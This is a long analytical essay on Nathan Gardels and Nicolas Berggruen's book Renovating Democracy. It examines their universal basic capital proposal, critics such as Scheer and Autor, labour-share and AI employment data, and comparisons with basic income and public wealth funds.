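# Renovating Democracy by Nathan Gardels and Nicolas Berggruen: automation, wealth and universal basic capital

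## The book, its argument and its reception

*Renovating Democracy: Governing in the Age of Globalization and Digital Capitalism* is a book on politics and economics by Nathan Gardels and Nicolas Berggruen. University of California Press published it in April 2019. Its economic chapter is about what Gardels and Berggruen call digital capitalism, an economy in which software, data and intelligent machines produce a growing share of wealth. They argue that ordinary people will receive less and less of that wealth through wages, so every citizen should own part of the capital that replaces labour. They call this policy universal basic capital. Most of the book is about populism, the repair of democratic institutions, and how the West should deal with China.

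Gardels is an editor who at the time ran The WorldPost, which the Berggruen Institute produced with *The Washington Post*. Berggruen is a billionaire investor and the chairman of Berggruen Holdings. The two founded the Berggruen Institute, a think tank concerned with governance, in 2010. Before *Renovating Democracy*, they had written one book together, *Intelligent Governance for the 21st Century*.

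*Renovating Democracy* draws heavily on Gardels and Berggruen's work in California, where the institute's projects included a reform group called the Think Long Committee. Californians can make law directly by collecting several hundred thousand signatures to put a proposal on the ballot. In Brookings' *Renovating Democracy* (2019), a public discussion with both authors at the Washington think tank, Gardels said the problem with this system was that, until 2014, nobody could change a proposal once it had qualified. A law that the reformers worked on with Governor Jerry Brown now lets the legislature negotiate with a proposal's sponsors when they have a quarter of the signatures they need. Gardels credited the new procedure with the state's minimum wage law and its digital privacy act.

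### What the four chapters cover

Chapter 1 is a short account of the populist surge. Gardels and Berggruen think Donald Trump was elected and populist parties rose in Europe because organised interests had captured democratic institutions, which then failed to deal with globalisation and fast technological change.

In chapter 2, Gardels and Berggruen discuss the design of democracy, mostly through American history. The Founders wanted a republic that would check popular opinion by delegating authority. The Progressives, reformers of around 1900 who faced railroad trusts and cronyism in city government, added the ballot initiative and professional administration. Gardels and Berggruen want to combine both approaches by adding assemblies of randomly chosen citizens who study a question before the public votes on it. At Brookings, Gardels gave the example of Ireland, where such assemblies considered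 abortion before voters removed the ban from the constitution.

Chapter 4, the longest, is about China and globalisation. In an excerpt that Gardels reprinted in *Weekend Roundup*, his column for the institute, he and Berggruen ask the United States and China to jointly guarantee open trade, stable finance and climate protection, while each keeps its own political system.

Gardels and Berggruen make the case for universal basic capital in chapter 3, "Redrawing the Social Contract". According to the table of contents, it runs from page 81 to page 112, about a sixth of the main text and roughly half the length of the chapter before or after it. The proposal is therefore an outline, and they present it as one. In the introduction, they describe the whole book as "a point of departure" and say that they want concrete propositions for others to criticise and amend.

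### Two paradoxes

In another *Weekend Roundup*, Gardels describes the core of the book as two paradoxes about governing. The first is that because social media bring more people into politics than ever before, a country needs stronger impartial institutions to establish facts, weigh trade-offs and build lasting agreement. The second is that the more dynamic and innovative an economy is, the more robust its safety net has to be. Many people would expect a fast-growing economy to leave fewer people in need of help.

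*The Answer to Rising Inequality Isn’t Redistribution*, a 2019 Berggruen Institute article that condenses the chapter, traces the economic paradox to new technology. It argues that both simple automation and artificial intelligence are cutting the link between having a job and the growth of productivity and wealth. A company can raise its output without hiring in proportion, so fewer people earn a living from producing that output, and income from routine tasks may disappear altogether.

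Berggruen told the Brookings audience that as digital goods and intellectual property grow more valuable, wealth will concentrate further and workers will own less of what the economy creates. Economists would describe this as a fall in the labour share, the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits; most of the rest goes to owners of capital. Drawing on the French economist Thomas Piketty's book on inequality, Gardels likewise argued that the main divide is between people who receive a return on capital and people who live off their labour.

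Innovation will keep disrupting work, and a safety net tied to a particular job fails when that job disappears. Gardels and Berggruen want to "protect workers instead of jobs" by providing health care and other benefits that people keep when they change jobs. They point to the Nordic policy of flexicurity, which combines easy hiring and firing with such benefits. They also propose the ownership share, so that people whose wages shrink have some other income.

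These remedies address two different problems, which Gardels and Berggruen tend to treat as one. If innovation only moves people from job to job, portable benefits and retraining would help a great deal, and there would be no special reason to hand out shares. The case for universal basic capital depends on a stronger forecast, of a lasting fall in the part of income that comes from wages. Someone could accept the economic paradox as stated and still reject that forecast.

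### Predistribution and its neighbours

Gardels and Berggruen call their economic programme predistribution. It means expanding people's skills and assets before they earn their market incomes, whereas redistribution means taxing incomes or wealth after they arise and spending the proceeds on others. In *Universal Capital*, the Berggruen Institute defines predistribution as sharing wealth broadly while the economy is producing it.

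The skills half of the programme is mainly public higher education. In an article, Gardels and Berggruen cite a 2017 study of American universities in which California State University, Los Angeles, came first for upward mobility. There, 9.9% of students rose from the poorest fifth of families to the top fifth of earners, compared with 1.9% at the average college.

The assets half is equity, or ownership shares in companies, which can rise or fall in value and may pay dividends. Citizens might hold it in personal accounts or through a public wealth fund (more often called a sovereign wealth fund), a pool of investments that a state holds for them. Gardels and Berggruen also mention a data dividend, which Governor Gavin Newsom of California had proposed. Companies that profit from people's data would pay it to the public.

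People easily confuse universal basic capital with the better-known universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no means test and no duty to work. The research group Epoch AI, in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, distinguishes the two much as Gardels and Berggruen do: under universal basic income the government pays everyone cash, and under universal basic capital it gives people assets of their own, such as a holding in an index fund.

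At Brookings, the discussion turned to how far predistribution differs from taxation. The moderator, the journalist Indira Lakshmanan, suggested that a founder who had to give citizens 30% of a new company would call it a new tax, and that Republicans in Congress would call it socialism. Berggruen answered that it was both socialism and capitalism, but conceded that "taxation accomplishes the same thing, but after the fact". He argued that the advantage of ownership was mostly psychological, because people who all hold a stake in the same companies are "in the same boat", while taxes set those who pay against those who receive.

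Gardels and Berggruen are inconsistent about how much redistribution they would keep. The book's introduction describes predistribution as a complement to redistribution, which would still pay for public higher education and other public goods. In the article they are more combative and contrast "paying ourselves" with paying "ever more exorbitant taxes to fund the income of others", though they object only to relying *mostly* on transfers. The milder version is easier to defend, because the skills half of their proposal depends on universities that need public money.

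### Reviews, endorsements and interviews

The book seems to have drawn few independent reviews, and no prominent hostile one. The publisher's page for *Renovating Democracy* quotes three press notices. *Town & Country*, a lifestyle magazine, called Gardels and Berggruen a "brainy duo" and the book necessary, if not light, reading. A reviewer in the academic journal *European Legacy* gave polite but limited praise, finding the analysis of globalisation and technology useful and calling the book "a useful supplement to existing studies".

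The remaining notice is *Democracy is Floundering*, a 2019 interview with Gardels and Berggruen in The Economist, which Berggruen's website reposted in 2021. In a short introduction, the magazine calls the book "a romp through all that's going wrong with politics" and credits the pair with concentrating on solutions, but remarks that a billionaire investor is an unlikely source for such sobering material. It loosely defines universal basic capital as "financial support from the state so people invest", which suggests a subsidy for saving. Gardels and Berggruen argue instead that citizens should own a stake whether or not they have anything to invest.

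The interviewer first asked whether democracy was working fine and its results merely failed to please "comfortable cosmopolitans". Gardels and Berggruen replied that democracy depends on impartial rules and a habit of compromise as well as elections, and that these rules and this habit had decayed.

Praise from other public figures is far more plentiful. The publisher's page carries fourteen endorsements, including ones from Francis Fukuyama, Anthony Giddens, Fareed Zakaria and the former president of Brazil Fernando Henrique Cardoso. A publisher picks endorsements to sell a book, so they are weak evidence of what critics thought. Gardels blurred the difference between endorsements and reviews in his column when he wrote that "the reviews" showed the book had struck a chord, and then quoted Zakaria and Giddens. Another endorser, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, sat on the Berggruen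 Institute's board, according to the institute's notice of a joint public event, *Renovating Democracy with Nicolas Berggruen, Reid Hoffman and Nathan Gardels*. None of the fourteen endorsements mentions universal basic capital, although the political scientist Margaret Levi praises the authors' sensitivity to the distribution of wealth.

Some of the interviewers were friendly too. Yascha Mounk, who interviewed both authors for Slate's *Brainstorming Ways To Rekindle Democracy* (2019), had endorsed the book. Berggruen sat on one of Brookings's advisory committees, as its vice president Bruce Jones said at the start of the event. The most searching criticism came from a journalist who liked the book and recommended it.

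### Scheer's objection

Robert Scheer, the editor of the news site Truthdig, interviewed Berggruen for his podcast in 2019. Scheer repeatedly expressed the doubt behind the headline of Truthdig's piece, *Can We Trust Billionaires to Save Democracy?* ScheerPost has the full transcript.

Scheer called the proposed solution "excellent" and compared a public stake in technology companies with the way Norway and Alaska share their oil wealth. But he objected that Gardels and Berggruen had left out the people who would bring it about. Reform in capitalist societies, he said, has generally come from popular resistance and seldom from the goodwill of the affluent. Gardels and Berggruen cite Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, but Scheer argued that it came about because unemployed people organised and veterans demanded pensions. He said the same of civil rights, women's rights and the living wage in Los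 Angeles, yet found no discussion of such movements in the book. He also thought Gardels and Berggruen treated populism as an enemy by associating it with Trump, when Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders were populists as well.

Scheer also distrusted the elites on whom Gardels and Berggruen seemed to rely instead. He argued that well-mannered, well-educated people had sold mortgage securities they later admitted they did not understand, and families lost their savings. Elites had also lied about the reasons for the Iraq war. The book's sources include Henry Kissinger and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and Scheer doubted that such people, however sincere at conferences, would give up an arrangement that served them. He added that Gardels and Berggruen had neglected an older remedy, in which government breaks up monopolies and regulates the use of private data.

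Berggruen replied that change is difficult. France had elected Emmanuel Macron to make reforms, but when he tried, protesters filled the streets for twenty Saturdays in a row. Berggruen called populism a symptom of discontent on the right and the left, and said that its existence was healthy but its expression could turn dangerous. When Scheer pressed him about elites, he conceded that the people who had led Western societies had perhaps grown tired, accepted Scheer's word "corrupted", and said they would probably not supply the answers. He maintained that a society still needs leadership, and he expected "new elites of some kind". He said new ideas could come from anywhere, very often from below, and that his institute existed to encourage them.

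This does not answer Scheer's question about who would force the change through, because Berggruen talked mainly about where new ideas come from. Founders would have to give up part of their companies, so the policy will meet resistance from people with money and lobbyists, and Berggruen named no group with the strength and the motive to overcome it. The French example arguably supports Scheer, because a reformer at the top met opposition from a public that had not agreed to the reforms.

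Scheer overstated his case in one respect, because the Progressives, who were a reform movement, feature prominently in chapter 2. Gardels told the Brookings audience that antitrust law, labour law and women's suffrage all came out of the states in the Progressive Era. California's ballot initiative also gives ordinary people a way to apply pressure, and the minimum wage law that Gardels credited to the 2014 procedure closely resembles the living wage that Scheer cited as a victory from below.

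Still, Gardels and Berggruen are much more interested in how institutions should filter popular demands than in how people organise to make them. At Brookings, Gardels discussed a 2019 California law that reclassified many contractors, including Uber and Lyft drivers, as employees. He described the ride-hailing companies and the unions as opposing organised interests, with the public having no voice between them. Unions are the sort of movement Scheer had in mind. Gardels's alternative was a citizens' assembly, but he said the Irish one had worked partly because parliament asked for it and had to consider its findings. He did not explain who would press a reluctant legislature to ask for such an assembly, or to take up universal basic capital.

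## The claim that machines separate wealth from work

The forecast behind universal basic capital is that machines will displace jobs, pay will fall behind productivity as the labour share shrinks, and ownership of capital will become more concentrated. These three claims can be tested separately with statistics, and one could come true without the others. Everyone could keep a job while more of national income went to shareholders, and a stock market boom could concentrate wealth without any machine replacing a worker.

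Gardels and Berggruen gave no numbers or deadline for their predictions. In 2019 they wrote of "the decades ahead", so the seven years since can only show whether the economy is moving in the direction they expected.

### Jobs

In their 2019 article for the Berggruen Institute, Gardels and Berggruen wrote that income from employment would "diminish and even disappear where tasks are routinized". Gardels was slightly more careful in *A Global Revolt Against The Rich Is Coming*, a column from early 2019, where he wrote that it would "perhaps even largely disappear".

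If machines were displacing people faster than they found new work, unemployment should have risen. In April 2019, when the book came out, the US rate was 3.6%. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), it was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. But employers shed 6,000 jobs that month, after adding an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year.

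The unemployment rate can also hide displacement, because it excludes people who have given up looking for work. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported that the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year. But machines do not seem to be the main reason. The number of people who wanted a job but were not looking for one fell by 547,000 in November, and fewer people said they had stopped looking because there was no work for them. Among people with a bachelor's degree, who do much of the office work that AI is best at, unemployment fell from 2.9% to 2.4% over the year.

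Totals like these could still hide trouble in particular occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on this. It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million workers, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could do, and compares employment growth since November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Employment grew by about 6% across the sample, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

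Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed groups had kept pace with the others, it would now stand at 110% of its 2022 level instead of 89%. That is a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people and have not dismissed more of them. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to complete tasks outright, while employment is flat or rising where people use it to assist their own work.

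Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and they tested several other explanations. In their regression, young workers' employment fell by 18 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves that figure unchanged, and adjusting for remote work reduces it to 15. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces it to 9. The last result may mean that something else has hurt educated young people, such as schooling lost in the pandemic. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for graduates may also remove part of AI's own effect.

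Two further problems make me-too confidence in the 19% figure unwise.

The exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic, and some of their later decline only reversed that boom, although the gap has since gone well past its old level. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the ADP payroll sample but only 2 in the Census Bureau's national American Community Survey.

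Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for job losses using the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They compared June to August 2026, when new graduates enter the labour market, with the previous four summers. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly, even when they counted people who wanted a job but were not searching. The two results are compatible, because a graduate who cannot become a junior programmer may take a job in a less exposed occupation, and because small surveys miss modest changes.

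French evidence resembles the American payroll data. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post from October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. They find no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

*Universal Basic Capital*, a later paper by Berggruen and Gardels, relies more on predictions than on employment data. It cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as fearing that half of all white-collar jobs will disappear. Fairlie and Wu report his warning as applying to half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs, a much smaller number. They also note that Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected more displacement by now than has occurred.

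The general forecast about jobs has not come true so far. The narrower forecast about routine tasks has some support, because hiring of young people has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, though AI's part in that fall is still uncertain.

### Pay and the labour share

In American businesses outside farming, workers' share of output has fallen to 52.8%, the lowest since the official series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Second Quarter 2026, Revised*). The share was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, a period that includes the book's publication (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*).

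The labour share probably fell again in the third quarter of 2026. It equals what businesses pay workers per unit of output, divided by the price of that unit. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that labour cost per unit fell at an annual rate of 0.7%, so the labour share fell too unless businesses cut their prices at least as fast.

Most of the decline happened before modern AI. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts the share at 63.9% in early 2000. Workers had therefore lost roughly seven to ten percentage points by the 2010s, and have lost between one and four since. GDN Online attributes the long decline to factors such as weaker unions and globalisation. Gardels and Berggruen were right about the direction, but the trend they projected forward in 2019 was already decades old.

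Berggruen and Gardels also cite the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, which found that US productivity has grown by 86% since 1979 but hourly pay by only 27%. On those figures, pay would be about 46% higher today if it had kept up with productivity.

The size of this gap depends heavily on how one measures it. For the average worker, the relationship is:

real hourly pay = labour share × productivity × (price of what businesses produce ÷ price of what workers buy)

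The last term reflects the choice of price index. Suppose an hour's output and an hour's pay both double in dollars. If the prices of everything businesses produce rise by 50% while consumer prices rise by 60%, productivity has grown by 33% and real pay by only 25%, even though workers still receive the same share of the money. Consumer prices have tended to rise faster than output prices over the past few decades, partly because computers and other business equipment became so much cheaper. An economist who adjusts pay and output by the same index will find a smaller gap between pay and productivity.

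Benefits such as health insurance also count as pay, and leaving them out usually makes the gap look larger. In the year to September 2026, private-sector wages rose by 3.1% and benefits by 3.9%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026). After inflation, wages fell by 0.6%, but wages and benefits together fell by about 0.3%.

The Economic Policy Institute does include benefits. But it tracks production and nonsupervisory workers, about four-fifths of private employees, so its gap also reflects how much more managers' pay has grown than other workers'. That inequality has little to do with owners of capital. By a rough calculation, the fall in the labour share, even measured from its 1960 peak, would account for a pay shortfall of about 25%, well below the institute's 46%. The rest must come from prices, inequality among workers and differences in what the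 two series cover.

Pay is still falling behind productivity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that increase for the year to the third quarter of 2026, and pay fell slightly after inflation over almost the same period. It is much harder to show that AI is responsible. As Newsroom America noted, the official release for the third quarter did not explain what drove the changes. Even if AI has contributed little to productivity so far, it could still reduce the labour share if firms use it to replace workers at only a small saving.

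Studies of occupations exposed to AI disagree about pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower where people used AI heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers changed but base pay hardly did. Their records leave out bonuses and company shares, so they could have missed some of the adjustment. But Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, found the largest effect among low-paid service workers and none among top earners. Low-paid workers had won unusually large raises just after the pandemic, and the end of those raises could look like an effect of AI.

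The claim about pay has held up better than the one about jobs as a description of who receives the income, but machines have not been proven to be the cause.

### Who owns the capital

Wealth was concentrating well before the book appeared. Gardels, in *New Deal 2.0*, cites a Pew study that found upper-income families' share of total US wealth rose from 60% in 1983 to 79% in 2016, while middle-income families' share fell from 32% to 17%. One reason is that these groups own different assets. A study of American wealth from 1949 to 2016, which Berggruen and Gardels cite, found that middle-class wealth is mostly housing, while the rich mainly own business equity. When share prices rise faster than house prices, wealth concentrates, whether or not machines have replaced workers.

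Berggruen and Gardels say that the richest tenth owned 93% of US equities by 2024, and Gardels repeats the figure in the present tense in *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around*. Their source is an Axios article from 10 January 2024, which can only describe 2023 or earlier. The figure remains second-hand until someone checks it against the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, which estimate every quarter how much each wealth group owns. It also matters whether the figure includes shares held through workplace pensions, because many ordinary workers own shares that way.

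Gardels and Berggruen predicted that ownership would become *more* concentrated, and testing that forecast requires comparable figures for 2019 and now. Pew's upper-income families are a different group from the richest tenth, so the difference between 79 and 93 percent does not show a trend. The evidence supports the starting point, that ownership is very unequal, but does not establish that AI has made it more so.

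Berggruen and Gardels use Thomas Piketty's condition *r > g* to explain why the concentration of wealth should continue. Here *r* is the annual return on capital and *g* is the economy's growth rate. They say that inequality will rise whenever *r* is greater than *g*.

One hypothetical household owns $1 million in shares that return 5% a year, or $50,000 at first. It lives on a separate salary and reinvests the whole return. A second household owns nothing and earns $50,000 in wages, which grow with the economy at 2% a year. After twenty years, the shares are worth about $2.65 million and bring in $133,000 a year, almost 80% more than the second household's wages, which have reached $74,000.

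The result depends on the first household reinvesting everything. If spending and tax take $30,000 of the first year's $50,000, and the same proportion afterwards, its wealth grows by only 2% a year and the two incomes stay equal, even though *r* is still 5% and *g* is still 2%. Heirs who divide a fortune, or a crash that destroys part of it, can have the same effect. So can saving by the second household, if it manages to buy shares. The gap depends on how fast large fortunes grow after spending, taxes and losses, so Berggruen and Gardels state the condition too strongly. Their further point, that larger portfolios get more expert management, is better. If the rich earn higher returns than small savers, the gap can widen even when both save.

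### Autor's objection

The labour economist David Autor disputes the assumption that AI must make workers less valuable. He argues that it could help rebuild the middle class by enabling less specialised workers to do some tasks that now require a highly trained professional. He says employers and governments could choose to bring this about, but does not predict that it will happen by itself.

Berggruen and Gardels reply that this would only raise *g*, the growth rate in Piketty's condition, and that "the fundamental dynamic that drives growing inequality remains in place". They would rather give more people a share of *r*, the return on capital, through citizen ownership.

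That reply is too hasty, because faster wage growth could close most of the gap even with *r* still greater than *g*. If wages in the example grew by 4% a year instead of 2%, the second household would earn about $110,000 after twenty years, against the first household's $133,000. Higher wages would also make it easier for a household to save. If Autor is right, universal basic capital is much less urgent.

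The payroll data only partly support Autor's view. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster in occupations where people use AI to assist their work. But Autor hopes AI will open skilled work to people who lack experience, and firms are hiring fewer of the youngest workers in the most exposed occupations.

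## How universal basic capital would work, compared with universal basic income

A government introducing universal basic capital would have to decide where the shares come from, who holds them, what people receive and whether they may sell. In 2019 Gardels and Berggruen concentrated on where the shares would come from. They suggested several very different ways to obtain them and did not choose between them.

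### Where the shares come from

The most conventional route, which Gardels and Berggruen described to The Economist, is a savings account for everyone, invested in something like a mutual fund, so that each saver would own a small piece of many companies. But many people have nothing to put in. Berggruen and Gardels later cited a Nasdaq survey in which half of Americans had less than $500 in savings, and concluded that the government would have to provide seed money. They also describe an idea in which the government would lend the account holder $1,000, to be repaid without interest after 18 years. At a return of 5% a year, the account would grow to about $2,400, and the holder would keep $1,400. The government would lose the interest, and someone would have to bear the loss if the shares were worth less than $1,000 at the end.

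Gardels and Berggruen also proposed platform cooperatives, companies such as ride-hailing services that belong to the people who use them or work for them. Everyone in a neighbourhood could own part of the services that operate there. In *Here's how blockchain can reduce inequality*, Berggruen imagined a fleet of self-driving vehicles in which every resident owns a fraction of each vehicle and receives a fraction of the fares. A blockchain, a shared ledger with copies on many computers, would record each resident's share, but somebody would still have to pay for the vehicles. Local ownership would also be unequal, because a share in Manhattan's taxis is worth more than a share in a small town's.

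A third suggestion was to pay people for their data. Patients who share their medical records would receive royalties from drugs developed using those records, and Newsom's data dividend would apply a similar principle to big technology companies. Royalties are income, so they don't give people ownership of capital unless a fund collects and invests them. In their later essay, Berggruen and Gardels propose that the companies pay into a state fund of this kind, in which every adult has an account.

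The public could also receive new shares when a company that benefited from publicly funded research first sells stock to investors. If the company had 98 million shares and issued 2 million more to the public, the public would own 2% and every earlier owner's stake would shrink slightly. The argument is that taxpayers took some of the early risk and deserve part of the return. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, apply this argument to AI companies, which rely on research that American government agencies paid for. It would be hard to measure how much each company owes to public research, and a company could avoid the rule by staying private. Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, makes a broader proposal in *A Tax on Robots* (2024). He argues that users as well as taxpayers help to build big technology companies' capital, so these companies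 should issue new shares to a public trust that pays everyone a dividend.

Berggruen described the remaining route in his interview with Scheer, which ScheerPost transcribed. Someone who started a business in California would give the state a stake in it and might pay a lower tax rate in return. The stakes would go into one large fund, and he expected a few big successes to be worth much more than the failures cost.

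The state would pay for these stakes by giving up tax revenue. A 10% tax on profits already entitles it to a tenth of them, much as a non-voting stake would. If the exchange is fair, the state is no richer on average and holds a riskier asset. If it is also voluntary, founders who expect to become very rich will keep their shares and pay the tax, while those with poor prospects will give up shares instead. The state would therefore probably have to make the contribution compulsory, and Lakshmanan's objection at Brookings would apply again.

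### Who holds the shares and what they receive

Berggruen and Gardels describe their basic model as a wealth fund in which citizens have individual accounts. They point to several existing funds, but these work quite differently from one another.

Norway has built up a $1.8 trillion state fund from North Sea oil. Berggruen's blockchain article suggests that every Norwegian gets a cut of the profits, but Epoch AI notes that Norway uses the fund to provide public services. Norwegians benefit through schools and hospitals and have no personal account. Alaska, by contrast, uses its oil money to pay residents a regular cash dividend.

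Berggruen has called digital wealth the oil of the 21st century. But technology companies already belong to their shareholders, whereas the oil lay under Norwegian and Alaskan territory. Norway's fund also depends on heavy taxation. Huang and Manning point out that the country taxes oil at 78% and puts the proceeds into the fund. Norway's example therefore doesn't fit easily with a sharp contrast between taxing wealth and sharing it from the start.

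In Australia, workers and their employers must pay into individual retirement accounts, which together are now worth more than the country's annual GDP. Berggruen and Gardels call this system "perhaps the best example" of people sharing directly in rising productivity. But it fits their own forecast badly, because contributions depend on wages and a worker whose job disappears stops building up capital. They accept that a fund for an economy with far fewer jobs needs "further thought".

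The fund that Berggruen described to Scheer is closest to Norway's. The fund's income would reach citizens "by contributing to the budget", and a blockchain would show each person their share. Someone could therefore own a share without receiving any money from it. The income might pay for health care or reduce other taxes, but it would not replace a lost wage.

Who holds the shares also determines who can influence the companies. Epoch AI, which treats a public wealth fund as a separate policy from universal basic capital, ranks the options by how much control they give citizens. Under a basic income, citizens can influence companies only by electing politicians who tax and regulate them. With a public fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder, and it keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad. Personal ownership gives the votes and dividends directly to citizens. The ranking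 is not strict, because a democratically run fund that uses its votes forcefully might give citizens more influence than millions of small individual holdings, since very few people would study a company's accounts to decide how to vote a $100 stake.

The Harvard labour economist Richard Freeman would begin with employee ownership. In *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work* (2018), he expects robots to become better and cheaper substitutes for people, which pushes down pay wherever the two compete. He therefore wants workers to own more of their own firms, and both workers and citizens to own more of the wider economy through pension funds and public wealth funds. Employee ownership gives people a stake in the particular machines that might replace them. But Freeman reports that the share of private-sector jobs in American firms with employee stock ownership plans had levelled off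 at about 10%. Workers in these firms can also lose their jobs and savings together if the firm fails, and employee ownership gives nothing to people without jobs.

### Whether people may sell

If people can sell their shares, many of the poorest will sell early. Someone with overdue rent has more reason to sell than someone with savings, and the buyers will mostly be people with cash to spare. Within a generation, ownership could be nearly as concentrated as before.

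A government could lock the accounts until retirement, as Australia largely does. It could also copy Alaska, where residents can spend their dividend but have no share in the fund to sell. Either rule prevents people from selling early, but both have drawbacks. A locked account doesn't help a 35-year-old who has just lost a job, and it stops people from using the money for something they need more than shares.

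Epoch AI gives three reasons why the state might require people to hold capital instead of giving them cash. People given cash might save too little or invest badly. Concentrated ownership could give the very rich too much political power, which harms everyone else. And a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of individuals, including in private companies that small investors cannot buy.

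The stricter the rules on selling shares, the more universal basic capital resembles a basic income. A share that its owner can never sell or borrow against is a right to a regular payment, which differs from a basic income mainly because it rises and falls with company profits.

### Instead of a basic income or on top of it

*Renovating Democracy* seems to propose universal basic capital on top of a basic income. The publisher's table of contents lists a section called "Universal Basic Income as a Floor" in chapter 3, but the one in an e-book preview does not. In that arrangement, the basic income would guarantee a minimum, and the ownership stake would add to it as the economy grew.

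Outside the book, Berggruen and Gardels have mostly presented basic capital and basic income as competing proposals. In his blockchain article, Berggruen grants that a basic income provides a floor but says it does little about inequality. He told Scheer that they were proposing basic capital "as opposed to" basic income, though he agreed in the same conversation that workers are entitled to the necessities of life whether or not they have a job. In the later essay, Berggruen and Gardels are harsher, calling basic income a "redistributive handout" that deprives people of the purpose they get from work and divides society into givers and takers.

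The milder position is more practical because a new fund takes decades to grow, and people who lose their jobs before then will need cash. Others who have studied the problem often combine basic capital with basic income, or start with income. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists basic income, sovereign wealth models and equity sharing together as possible responses to unprecedented unemployment. A Google DeepMind research paper, *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 policies and recommends building on a negative income tax, a payment that shrinks as a person earns more. Its ranking relies on an automated evaluation by multiple agents, so it deserves some caution. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in a DeepMind Institute essay also titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, judge eleven policies separately on welfare, agency, feasibility and durability. Separating welfare from agency is useful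 because a generous basic income could keep people comfortable while giving them no say over the companies that pay for it.

### Whether a basic income leaves the cause in place

Berggruen and Gardels argue that a basic income "does not alter the dynamic of inequality" that Piketty identified. Huang and Manning likewise think income transfers mostly treat symptoms, because a few people would still own the AI that produces the wealth.

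How a basic income affects the wealth gap depends on who pays for it. A basic income funded by a tax on wages would leave the owners of capital alone. A tax on capital income reduces the return that owners can reinvest, which is the return Piketty compares with economic growth. If shares earn 5% a year and the government takes two-fifths of that, large fortunes grow by at most 3% a year. Recipients who spend the whole payment will still own no capital, but the wealth gap grows more slowly.

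*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of an economy in which AI can do all essential work. In the model, production needs physical capital, such as computers and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. Once AI makes thinking abundant, physical capital becomes the scarce input and its owners receive nearly all the income, so taxes on wages raise almost nothing. Growiec and colleagues argue that either universal basic capital or a basic income funded by capital taxes could lastingly reduce inequality, because both redirect capital income.

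Universal basic capital and universal basic income can be identical in effect. Suppose the government takes 2% of the shares in every company without paying for them, divides the dividends equally and forbids anyone to sell. If companies pay $1 trillion a year in dividends, the public receives $20 billion, or about $58 for each US resident. A 2% tax on the same dividends would raise the same $20 billion from the same owners, and the government could pay each resident the same $58 as a basic income. The policies differ if the government buys the shares at full price with money from a wage tax, because workers then pay for the shares and the former owners lose nothing.

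If the public owned real shares instead of taxing dividends, it would also gain from companies that pay no dividend because they reinvest all their profits, as many young technology companies do. It could vote as a shareholder, and it would keep its claim on a company that moved to another country. A government that buys shares instead of taking them might also discourage investment less. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites the economist Giacomo Corneo, who argues that a public fund can collect and share out capital income without the economic damage that very high income tax rates cause.

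Huang and Manning's best argument for ownership is that it would give people a claim on the returns from AI before mass unemployment. If governments wait until then to redistribute, the owners of AI may be powerful enough to avoid the taxes, and people whose labour nobody needs will have little bargaining power. But Huang and Manning acknowledge that a basic income could also provide this claim if it began early enough for people to invest in skills and technology. Epoch AI observes that rich countries already support many people whose labour employers do not value highly, especially the elderly, so transfers may have more durable political support than this argument assumes.

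A public fund is also vulnerable to politics. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend roughly in half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut in 2017. Alaskans had no individual shares in the fund to defend in court. Personal accounts would probably be harder for a government to take money from, though it could still tax dividends more heavily, just as it could cancel a basic income.

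### Purpose, and what cash does to work

The argument about purpose is weaker. In a common version of it, The New Republic argues that a basic income can replace a worker's wages but not the identity that came with the job, so displaced workers should own the capital that replaced them. But a dividend is also just income, and someone who lives on one has no more colleagues or reasons to get up in the morning than someone who lives on a basic income of the same size. Ownership may give people more pride or a feeling of being "in the same boat", as Berggruen hopes, but he and Gardels offer no evidence that it does.

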